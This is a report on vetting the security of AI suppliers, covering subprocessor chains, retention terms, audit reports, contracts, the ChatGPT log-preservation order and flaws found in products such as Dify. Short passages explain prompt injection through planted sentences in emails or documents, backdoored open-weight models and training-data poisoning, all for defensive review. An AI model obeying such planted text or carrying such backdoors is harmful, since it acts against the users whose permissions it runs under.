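# Assessing the security and access controls of AI systems run by suppliers

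## What the customer hands over and how an AI supplier differs from other suppliers

Most organisations that use an AI model send text, files or code to a supplier, which runs the model and returns an answer. Anyone assessing the supplier's security has to determine from outside whether the customer's data is safe while others hold it. They also have to determine whether the supplier is running the model it promised, free of tampering, a property known as model integrity.

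The supplier may not have built the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network and its weights, from the system, which is an application built on the model with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Running a model on an input to get an output is called inference. Many suppliers make only the application and buy inference from a model developer or from an inference host, a company that runs models for others on its own or rented machines. A subprocessor is any further company that the supplier uses and that handles the customer's data.

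Data can therefore leak from a firm the customer has never dealt with. Notion, which sells software for shared notes and documents, told its customers in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that intruders had reached transcripts of some AI chats at Fireworks, an inference host it used. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that one of the two October intrusions at Fireworks had come through a cloud provider.

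### One request, company by company

Notion describes its AI in enough detail for an outsider to trace a request through it. Suppose an employee asks the AI in the company workspace for the renewal date of a contract with a printing firm. The employee has signed in with a credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to access a system), and the customer's administrators have already decided which pages that account may open.

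Notion receives the question and passes it to a language model. If the answer needs a search of the workspace, the model writes a search query. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so pages on similar topics have similar embeddings. Notion has already made an embedding of every page and stores them with another company, Turbopuffer. Notion ranks the pages that match best and sends them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. An employee who types a dozen words may therefore also send out several contracts.

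Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their own models for Notion, while inference hosts such as Baseten and Modal provide machines for serving models. The company running the model holds the question, the pages and the answer during the computation, and often keeps some data afterwards. OpenAI, for instance, logs prompts and responses by default to look for abuse. It may also cache key/value tensors, the intermediate results of processing a prompt, to avoid repeating the work when a later request starts with the same text.

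A cloud provider supplies the underlying machines and storage. Amazon's AWS hosts and stores Notion's data, and inference hosts may also rent machines from a cloud provider. Suppliers also use monitoring services to find faults and intrusions. Notion uses Splunk for security and application logs. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025) lists Datadog for performance analytics, and Coalesce, a software supplier, lists LangSmith for monitoring language models. Such a service may receive full prompts or only timings and error codes, depending on how the supplier sets it up, and a customer can't tell which from a one-line entry in a list of subprocessors.

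At the start of November 2026, Notion listed thirty subprocessors, ten of which hosted or served models. They do not all hold the same data. *安全*, the security page of the AI code editor Cursor, sorts the companies in its chain by whether they see code or store it. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and three inference hosts saw code, AWS saw and stored it, and Turbopuffer stored only embeddings and disguised file names. Cursor acknowledges that researchers have turned some embeddings back into text, and that an intruder in its embedding database could learn something about a customer's code.

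The table lists what a customer's use of an AI system leaves behind in the supply chain. Fine-tuning here means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often the customer's own.

| Asset | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Application supplier; model developer or inference host | Notion: AI providers keep them for 30 days or fewer on ordinary plans, and most keep nothing on the Enterprise plan |
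| Abuse-monitoring logs | Model developer | OpenAI: up to 30 days by default, longer where the law or a security need requires it |
| Uploaded files | Application supplier; model developer | OpenAI: until the customer deletes them or an expiry date passes |
| Fine-tuning datasets and job records | Model developer or inference host | OpenAI: until the customer deletes them |
| Embeddings | Embedding database company | Notion: up to 60 days after deletion of the page |
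| Cached computations | The machines that run the model | OpenAI: at most 24 hours |
| Credentials | Every company in the chain | Until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Model weights | Model developer; inference host for open-weight and custom models | As long as the model stays in service |

Many suppliers offer zero data retention, a commitment not to store prompts and outputs after answering, but only within a stated scope. OpenAI requires prior approval for it and excludes uploaded files, stored embeddings and fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI also keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's setting. It can withdraw the option from particular customers for particular models with written notice.

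### The controls that guard it

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Notion's AI, for example, may use only content that the person asking could already open. The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which gives each person, program or key only the access its task needs. Hurel and colleagues list it alongside time-bound access, which lapses when the task is over. Cursor says it applies least privilege to its own staff's access to infrastructure and requires a second proof of identity, beyond a password, on AWS.

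Tenant isolation keeps one customer's data and processes apart from another's on shared machines. Notion describes its separation as logical, meaning it relies on software rather than separate hardware, so a fault in that software can expose one customer's data to another.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* gives typical terms: the AES-256 cipher for data at rest (on disk) and the TLS protocol, version 1.2 or later, for data in transit (between machines). These measures protect data from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable. They are little help against an intruder who signs in with a stolen credential, because the system decrypts data for anyone who signs in as a legitimate user.

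Logs record who did what and when, and a supplier cannot reconstruct a breach without them. For an AI supplier, they are also a risk, because a log of prompts is another copy of the customer's data. To reduce this risk, Cursor runs two nearly identical copies of each service. A gateway reads a marker on every request and sends those from customers in "privacy mode" to a copy in which the ordinary logging functions do nothing. If the marker is missing, Cursor treats the request as private, which is the safer default.

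### The ordinary supplier review

The routine for vetting software suppliers predates language models and has four parts. First, the customer sends a questionnaire on topics such as passwords, backups and staff vetting, which the supplier answers itself. Second, the customer reads an audit report, most often a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant tests a service company's controls against set criteria. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, while a Type 1 report covers only their design on a single date. Third, the supplier pays outsiders to try to break in, which is called a penetration test, and shares a summary. Cursor does this at least once a year. Fourth, the contract sets duties, deadlines for reporting a breach, and who pays.

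Together these show that the supplier has ordinary security discipline, that somebody independent has looked at part of it, and that the customer has a remedy if it fails. All of this still matters when the product is a model, since stolen credentials open an AI company's systems as readily as anyone else's. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which American hospitals and their suppliers wrote together, presents its AI checks as an addition to this review, not a replacement. It also warns that hospitals which stop at standard questionnaires and certificates will take on suppliers with weaknesses that surface later. That warning is practitioners' judgement rather than a measured result, but they plausibly observe that AI features often arrive through a firmware or software update to products the hospital already owns, so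 no purchase triggers a review.

### What AI adds

Training a model on a customer's data can leave that data in the model's weights. Models sometimes store training text in a form they can later reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. An administrator can delete a database record because it is kept in a known place, but a model spreads what it learns across its weights, so deleting the original file does not remove the data from the model. Cursor says that if it has trained a model on a user's data, it will not immediately retrain that model when the user deletes their account, though it will leave the data out of later models. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants contracts with hospitals to cover what happens after termination to models that have patient data embedded in them.

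A backup company can store a customer's files without being able to read them, if the customer keeps the key. An AI supplier normally cannot work that way, because the machine that runs the model needs the unencrypted text. The text may also be decrypted before it reaches that machine. For example, OpenAI uses a subprocessor, Cloudflare, whose regional service decrypts incoming requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses. Some suppliers let customers control the encryption keys for stored data, but the machine must still be able to read the data during inference.

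Conventional programs try to keep instructions and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email, document or web page can act as a command. This attack, called prompt injection, undermines authorisation because the planted sentence takes effect during a legitimate user's request, with that user's permissions, and every check passes. The usual source code scans do not find the weakness either because, in the Council's words, AI vulnerabilities are "often behavioral, not syntactic".

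The model can also change without the customer's knowledge. A company that depends on an ordinary software library can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that customers of hosted models can't count on this, because a provider can alter the weights, safety policies or serving software behind an unchanged address. Providers do so for safety, to save money or to move to other infrastructure, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 addresses at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Their method can't distinguish a new model from the same model on new hardware or software, so some of the 37 may not be model changes. Some changes come from insiders. In 2025 xAI blamed rogue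 employees for two incidents in which its chatbot Grok ran on altered standing instructions.

Finally, the chain of subprocessors is long and changes fast. *Cursor* (Willison, 2025) found a single host, Fireworks, for Cursor's custom models in May 2025; by April 2026 Cursor listed three. The change was larger for customers of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which had by default used OpenAI models on Microsoft's own Azure cloud. Berry (2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI itself as a subprocessor, so that requests could run on OpenAI's machines. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting would turn on automatically unless administrators acted before 24 July. Directions on Microsoft (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had been on by default since January, except in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association,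 and that data sent to them goes to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres. A customer that reviews its suppliers once a year would miss most of these changes. The time to object can also be short; Notion gives customers who subscribe to its notices ten days to object to a new subprocessor.

A customer also cannot simply map the supply chain for itself. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, but they note that private deals do not appear in such sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives further reasons why the end user may not know about a risk created earlier in the chain. Companies may keep the risk to themselves for commercial reasons or not realise they have created it, or it may arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's.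 In that last case, no single supplier could accurately answer a questionnaire about the risk, even if it wanted to.

### Three arrangements

How much each of these risks matters depends on whose model it is and who runs it.

With a hosted closed model, the developer keeps the weights secret and customers use the model only through an interface. The developer may run the model itself or license a large cloud company to run it, which affects where the customer's data goes. Microsoft states that data "does not leave Microsoft" when it hosts the model itself, whereas an outside AI subprocessor handles the data on its own systems. The customer's main exposures are the developer's retention of prompts and changes to the model made without notice. Such changes are hard to prove because outsiders have no reference copy to compare against. Theft of the weights would mainly hurt the developer. The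 weights contain the customer's data only if the developer trained on it, so a contract clause against training is important.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so many inference hosts can offer the same one. The weights don't need to be kept secret, and a customer with suitable machines can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the host's. The weak point is the host, which may be a company the customer has never heard of. It may serve a cheaper, compressed version under the original name. It may also have downloaded a copy with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 were in open-weight models. But hosts of open-weight models also supplied much of the sample, so the figure does not prove that these models change more often than closed ones.

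A model fine-tuned on customer data has the risks of its base model and some new ones. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the model's provider supplies the model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies its specialised data. The provider then holds the training file, and the tuned model's weights may have memorised parts of it, so anyone who steals the weights or gains permission to query the model may recover some of the data. Tenant isolation therefore has to cover the tuned model as well as the files. Anyone who can add examples to the training set can also attempt data poisoning, which means planting examples that change the model's behaviour as the attacker wishes. If the tuned model serves only one customer, the provider can delete that customer's data from it by destroying the model. If the supplier has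 mixed several customers' data into a shared model, it would have to retrain that model without the departing customer's data.

A single product often combines these arrangements. Cursor sends some requests to closed models and others to custom models on rented machines, so a reviewer has to ask about each route separately.

### What a reviewer can obtain

The supplier's questionnaires, audit reports and contracts are the easiest evidence to get. Security researchers attack working products and publish the faults they find. Controlled experiments measure how much text a model or its servers leak, and whether outsiders can detect an altered model. Some processors can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running on them. Experts have rated how well developers protect their model weights. Internet scans count the servers that AI companies have left exposed, and organisations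 describe their own practice in surveys. Incident reports describe past breaches, usually as told by the company that was breached.

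## What a supplier's documents show: questionnaires, audit reports and contracts

Questionnaires, audit reports and contracts all start with the supplier's description of itself. They differ in who checks that description and what the supplier risks if it is wrong.

| Document | Who checks it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Completed questionnaire | Often nobody | The supplier made these statements on this date |
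| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An accountant | The supplier had designed suitable controls by a given date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accountant, who tests samples | The controls in scope worked over a past period, apart from listed exceptions |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier runs a system for managing information security within a stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier runs a system for managing its AI work within a stated scope |
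| Contract | A court, if there is a dispute | What the supplier owes the customer |

### Questionnaires

Large suppliers are reluctant to fill in a different form for every customer, so industry groups publish standard ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards for cloud computing, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the original 2025 version (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Thirteen of the 247 are in a domain called Model Security. The Alliance also publishes separate auditing instructions for each kind of company in the supply chain, so the same control has one test for the model's developer and another for the customer.

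Under control MDS-08, the developer must "calculate and compare checksums using cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints" at least once a year and whenever the model changes hands. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, and a hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer that recorded it after training can later tell whether anyone has altered the stored copy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) also requires auditors to check who can edit the list of recorded hashes, since an intruder who can change both the model and the list can make the hashes match. Control MDS-09 requires the developer to sign each model cryptographically, so that the recipient can confirm where it came from.

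The customer's side of the same control is weaker. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors examine how the customer verifies the models or services it receives. But the customer of a hosted closed model never receives the model file, so it can't compute a hash and must rely on what the developer reports. Even if the developer honestly reports a matching hash, that hash verifies only the stored file. Confirming which file a server has loaded requires other methods, such as hardware attestation.

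Control IAM-10 requires that powerful access rights be "granted for a time limited period". The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors of model developers look for short-lived access tokens, safeguards against credentials leaking into logs or crash dumps, and restrictions on who can access weights, datasets and fine-tuning tools. No single person should have access to both the raw training data and the production models. Under IAM-11, customers should help decide, where applicable, who gets roles agreed to be high-risk. A hospital could use this to insist on approving any engineer who wants access to a model tuned on its patients' records.

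Under control DSP-14, a supplier must "disclose the details of any personal or sensitive data access by sub-processors" before the processing starts. The customer's auditors sample real transfers and check that the disclosure came first. They also expect an inventory of what each subprocessor can see and why. The one-line entries on most public subprocessor lists don't provide that much detail.

Some of the controls conflict with each other. Control LOG-15 calls for logging "all input events (content and metadata)", but a customer that has negotiated zero data retention wants the supplier to log no content. A supplier that truthfully answers yes to LOG-15 may be breaking its promise to that customer, unless the customer holds the logs. The questionnaire won't show whether it is, so the reviewer has to ask where the logs are and what they contain.

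The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) contains the 320 questions, with room for the supplier to justify its answers and give evidence. A supplier can easily answer yes to the Alliance's own example, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", so the justification is more useful than the yes. If a supplier answers the hashing question by naming the algorithm, where it keeps the hashes and the date of the last comparison, the customer has three facts to check, and the supplier has more to lose if they are false.

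The Cloud Security Alliance also wants customers to look beyond the questionnaire. It tells them to require certificates, audits or outside assessments of the training pipeline's security "rather than self-attestation". They should also demand a change log for the model that records each version, what changed in the data or architecture, the reason and the associated risks. It says auditors should confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits.

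The guidelines also contain mistakes. Control IAM-18 restricts the tools that an AI agent can use, but the checks listed under it in the guidelines for model developers concern consent to training and the removal of people's records from a model. An auditor who followed the list mechanically would mark the control as tested without checking any tool permissions.

### Who has checked the answers

Suppliers can publish their answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, at different levels of assurance. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, Level 1 is a self-assessment with no outside audit. Level 2 involves an independent assessment, which can extend an ISO certificate the supplier already has.

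A badge called Valid-AI-ted falls between the two. The Cloud Security Alliance says an AI-driven service analyses the supplier's self-assessment and awards the badge for a passing score. The service checks the supplier's answers but not the systems they describe, so a supplier could presumably pass with a good description of a control it had never switched on.

By May 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted to the AI registry, and Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). But a STAR listing doesn't have to include the AI questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), last updated in June 2025, contains a self-assessment against the Alliance's general cloud questionnaire. So does its *STAR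 Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026), which dates from the same month as the new AI matrix. A supplier described as "on the registry" may therefore have answered only questions written for any cloud service.

### Audit reports and what they leave out

For a SOC 2 report, the supplier's managers write a description of the system and hire an accountant to examine it. The report always covers security, and the managers decide whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body that owns the criteria for these reports, did not write the criteria for AI models. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed updates to them.

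The accountant then tests the controls. Suppose the supplier promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might check 25 of the 140 people who left during the year and find that two kept their access for a month. The report would list this as an exception, usually with a reply from the supplier's managers. The accountant's overall opinion can still be "unqualified", meaning favourable, if the exceptions are not serious enough to undermine the controls as a whole. A reader who stops at the opinion page will therefore miss the two late closures. A Type 1 report would not include them, because it covers only the design of the controls.

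The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents these reports as information that customers can use to assess the risks of outsourcing. The reports are not a pass mark, although suppliers tend to market them that way.

The supplier's managers also choose how to treat subcontractors, according to a comparison on file at the US Department of Labor (2022). Under the inclusive method, the accountant tests the subcontractor's controls too. The carve-out method excludes those controls from the examination and the report, although HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization* notes that the supplier must still monitor the subcontractor and that the accountant examines this monitoring. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that a carve-out report must list the controls that the supplier assumes its subcontractor has. Every SOC 2 report also lists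 the controls that the supplier assumes its customers have, and the accountant does not test the controls on either list.

A supplier's audit report can be clean without covering its AI. An imaginary supplier of contract-management software has a Type 2 report that covers all of 2025, has no exceptions and describes a web application and a database on Amazon's cloud. In March 2026 the supplier adds an assistant that answers questions about contracts by sending them to an inference host. When a customer asks for evidence in May, the supplier sends the 2025 report, which is accurate but does not cover the machines that now process the customer's contracts. The supplier may add a "bridge letter" for the months since December, but that is only its own statement that nothing important has changed.

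The next report might not help much, because the managers could describe the assistant as a separate product outside the scope, or include it and carve out the host. A reviewer can find the gap by tracing one request through the supply chain and checking whether each company it reaches appears in the system description. For a model developer, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure are all in scope.

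If the supplier's audit report doesn't cover the host, the customer can ask for the host's own report. The audit firm Schellman suggests asking whether the subcontractor received an unqualified opinion, whether the auditor noted exceptions that affect the service, and whether the controls expected of the subcontractor's customers are in place. The host's report may carve out its own cloud provider, so the customer may have to request and check that provider's report too.

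### ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits the company, issues a certificate for three years and returns each year for a shorter check. The certificate states its scope but includes no test results, so a customer can't tell from it whether former employees still have access. The customer should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the controls it has adopted and explains any it has left out.

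An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a supplier has a system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and people responsible for them. It doesn't show that a particular model is secure. The Cloud Security Alliance makes the same distinction, saying that ISO 42001 "demonstrates that the management system exists", while the Alliance's own matrix adds further controls.

Bregkou compares the matrix with several other frameworks. Of the 247 controls, ISO 42001 fully covers 145, partly covers 97 and misses 5. The EU's AI Act fully covers only 50 and misses 85, because it does not prescribe infrastructure security such as encryption or the protection of data centres. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, misses 104, but its writers deliberately left 97 of those to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The Alliance made these comparisons itself and has an interest in showing that its matrix adds something.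 Even so, they suggest that a supplier can claim to meet the AI Act, or hold only an AI certificate, while much of its ordinary security goes unexamined. The high figure for ISO 42001 measures only the overlap between two texts, and an auditor can certify a management system without testing each control in detail.

### Who checks the auditors

An American accounting firm that does SOC 2 work must have another firm review its practice every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In 2026 the AICPA issued guidance telling these reviewers to examine SOC 2 work more closely. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, who said some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms", which are software that gathers evidence for an audit and helps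 prepare the paperwork.

One such company, Delve, was accused of fraud in March 2026. An anonymous writer, DeepDelver, published a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports in *Delve*, and alleged that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its clients had never put in place. Delve was also accused of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending clients to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Development Corporate reports that the investigation found identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

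Delve denies it. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, the company said, "We have never signed an audit report," and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, and names three clients that announced they were moving to rivals. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve and its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, have since parted ways.

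The accusations rest on an anonymous writer's reading of leaked documents, some of them drafts. The 99.8% figure doesn't settle the matter, since a shared template would reproduce the same bad grammar in every report. A template would be a much weaker explanation for identical test results from companies with different systems. Even if Delve's defence is entirely true, it is useful to a customer because it puts the responsibility on the audit firm. The customer can look up that firm's licence and latest peer review, and ring the firm to confirm that it issued the report. These checks are worthwhile because, as IANS warns, liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, also draws a lesson for anyone who uses SOC 2 reports to vet suppliers, whatever the outcome for Delve.

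### NIST's guidance is unfinished

Some suppliers will also cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security catalogues that many American organisations use. Its two projects on securing AI are not yet developed enough for a supplier to claim compliance with them.

The broader one, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published an "initial preliminary draft" on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release an initial public draft in 2026 and a final version later. One of the profile's three focus areas, described in Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, covers the risks of bringing an AI system into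 an organisation's own environment, as most customers do.

The other project is closer to what a reviewer needs. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular kind of system. NIST plans AI overlays for five situations: using a language model, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI. The overlays are meant to cover training data and model weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive-AI overlay from January 2026, but no finished overlay.

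NIST gave the project its current title on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project was previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, and NIST did not change the documents it had already issued. Suppliers may therefore write COSAiS or COSIS, but both names refer to the same unfinished work.

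### Contracts

A contract gives the customer a claim if the supplier breaks a promise, but it doesn't prove anything about how the supplier works. The Cloud Security Alliance lists what a service agreement should cover, including the location of the service, security requirements, change management, incident procedures, audit rights, privacy and what happens on termination. The details of these clauses matter more than usual for an AI supplier.

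The big developers' 2025 business terms had similar rules on training. Anthropic ruled out training on customer content, OpenAI required the customer's explicit agreement, and Google Cloud required the customer's permission or instruction. Customers should check the exceptions more carefully than the general rule. With some suppliers, an employee who rates an answer with a thumbs-up sends the whole conversation back as feedback, which the supplier may treat differently from other data. A clause that forbids training "foundation models" might leave the supplier free to train a smaller model that ranks search results, so the customer should make sure the clause covers every model.

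Zero data retention is stronger than a promise to delete, because a supplier can't lose what it never stored. Fireworks had stored chat transcripts that intruders could find. But each supplier defines "zero" differently, and OpenAI is not the only one with exclusions. In 2025 Anthropic still kept the results of its automated safety checks. Google kept prompts and outputs for 30 days when a customer used its search engine to ground a model's answers in web pages, and customers could not turn off this storage. A customer could sign a zero-retention agreement with any of the three and then lose its protection by switching on a single feature. The contract should therefore list the features it covers, and the customer's administrators should block the rest.

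A zero-retention agreement also binds only the company that signed it. If an application supplier has one with its model developer but keeps chat histories itself, the customer's text is still stored. The customer needs matching terms from every company that handles the text, or a clause that requires its own supplier to obtain them.

Terms on deleting data at the end of a contract can also be too narrow. The Cloud Security Alliance's control IPY-04 requires an agreement to state the format in which customers can retrieve their data, how long the supplier will store it, which data is covered and how the supplier will delete it. Auditors of model developers also check whether the terms on retrieving data extend to model weights, logs and metadata. This matters to a customer that paid for fine-tuning, because a clause about "customer data" may not cover a model trained on that data.

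Suppliers' promises about model changes usually concern retirement. Anthropic, for example, committed in 2025 to giving at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. This gives customers time to move, but it doesn't cover changes to the safety filters, serving software or numerical precision of a model that stays in service. A better clause would define a change broadly enough to include these and require the kind of change log that the Alliance recommends. The customer would still need a way to detect changes the supplier didn't report.

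Notice of a breach has to pass along the whole chain of suppliers. If an inference host has 72 hours to tell the application supplier, which then has 72 hours to tell the customer, the customer may hear six days after the host found out, even though both companies met their deadlines. Notion's subprocessor clause gives customers ten days to object to a new company, which leaves little time to obtain and read its audit report. Under such clauses, a customer whose objection fails often has no remedy except to leave.

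Audit rights are often weaker than they look. Large suppliers commonly let customers exercise them by reading the supplier's SOC 2 report, and if that report leaves out the model-serving system, the audit doesn't cover it either. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check whether the customer can audit the supplier's subcontractors when necessary. Small customers will seldom get that right from a large provider, but they may have more success asking specific questions, such as who can read the abuse-monitoring logs.

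### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can force a supplier to break its promise to delete data. OpenAI normally deleted a chat within 30 days after the user removed it. But in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against the company, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

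The order covered users of the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, its Team version for small businesses, and ordinary customers of the API, the interface through which programs use the models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The difference between a deletion promise and a zero-retention agreement therefore mattered to business customers. If two API customers had sent the same contract to the same model in June 2025, one with a deletion promise and the other with a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep only the first customer's copy.

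OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang approved the change on 9 October. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion schedule, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. Chats that users had deleted during those four and a half months therefore remained stored after the order ended, even though the users had been promised deletion.

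A standard questionnaire would not have revealed this risk. Control DSP-18 of the Alliance's matrix requires suppliers to explain how they respond to requests for personal data from law-enforcement authorities, but this order came from a civil lawsuit between private companies. A contract can't stop a court from issuing such an order, but it can require the supplier to tell the customer promptly about any order to preserve or disclose the customer's data, to contest orders that are too broad, and to store any data it must keep separately from other data, with access for as few people as possible.

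### Duties that stay with the customer

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these clauses compulsory when a supplier handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The customer, if it decides why and how the data is used, is the controller, and the supplier is the processor. Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must limit the processor to documented instructions, let the controller object to new subprocessors and allow for audits, including inspections. It must also require the processor to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or member state law requires the processor to keep it. An American court order to keep the data is not an exception, so a supplier that received one could face conflicting duties.

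Article 32 requires both parties to take security measures that suit the risk and to test them regularly. Certificates can help to show that a supplier's guarantees are sufficient, but under the regulation they are only one element of the proof. A hospital that sent patient records to an inference host not covered by its supplier's audit could not defend itself with the audit report alone. After a breach, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

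Banks, insurers and other financial firms have further duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. They remain fully responsible for what they outsource and must keep a register of their technology contracts. A contract for a critical or important function must give the firm and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier, and must include a plan for leaving the supplier. For these functions, detailed rules under DORA also forbid firms to rely solely on certificates and audit reports over time, so a bank can't simply accept an AI supplier's SOC 2 report in place of an inspection.

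The AI Act puts most of its security duties on the companies that make AI systems. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to protect their models and the machines that run them. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must guard against data poisoning and other attacks. Customers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, monitor it and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A customer whose supplier stores nothing may have to keep those logs itself. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Customers should check the text in force before they rely on either date.

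## Security research on working products: separation of customers, permissions and prompt injection

A contract can promise that only authorized people and programs will reach a customer's data. Security researchers test such promises by signing up for a product, or sending it an email, and seeing what they can reach. A flaw they publish is strong evidence about one product at one time, particularly when the supplier confirms it. A product with no published flaws may be safe or may not have been tested. Much of this research comes from companies such as Wiz and Cato Networks, which sell protection against the problems they report, so their warnings about the whole industry are less reliable than their accounts of what they reached.

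Access to an AI product has four layers: the customer's users, the supplier's staff, the programs and keys that connect systems, and the AI assistant, which reads data using someone's permissions.

### The customer's users

With single sign-on, employees log in to the AI product through their employer's identity system. The employer can then require a second proof of identity for every connected product and, when somebody leaves, close one account instead of a separate one for each product. On its own, though, closing that account only blocks new logins. The former employee may still have a session open, and any API key they created may keep working because programs that use a key don't go through the login page. Some products can end the sessions and disable the keys when the identity system notifies them that an account has closed.

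The customer should ask whether it can require single sign-on for everyone, and whether that costs extra. It should also ask how soon open sessions end after an account is removed, and what happens to that user's keys, shared chats and connections to other systems, such as a mailbox. A good answer gives a time for each, preferably in minutes, rather than just saying that the supplier supports single sign-on.

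An administrator of an AI product can change which data leaves the company by connecting the assistant to the company's file store or switching on a feature that zero data retention doesn't cover. A good product has a separate role for such decisions and keeps a log of them that the customer can export.

Roles protect data only if the software checks them on every request. Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, failed to do this in several places. The security firm Zafran found four flaws, one rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. According to SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps*, attackers could read private chats from other customers' applications and preview their documents. SecurityBrief explains that the preview function checked the requested file's type but not whether the user had permission to see it. Dify fixed this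 flaw and two of the others in version 1.14.2. Anyone running their own copy had to install the update, so a supplier that builds on Dify should be able to say which version it runs.

A customer can look for the simplest faults of this kind with two trial accounts, by uploading a document to one and trying to open its address from the other.

### The supplier's staff

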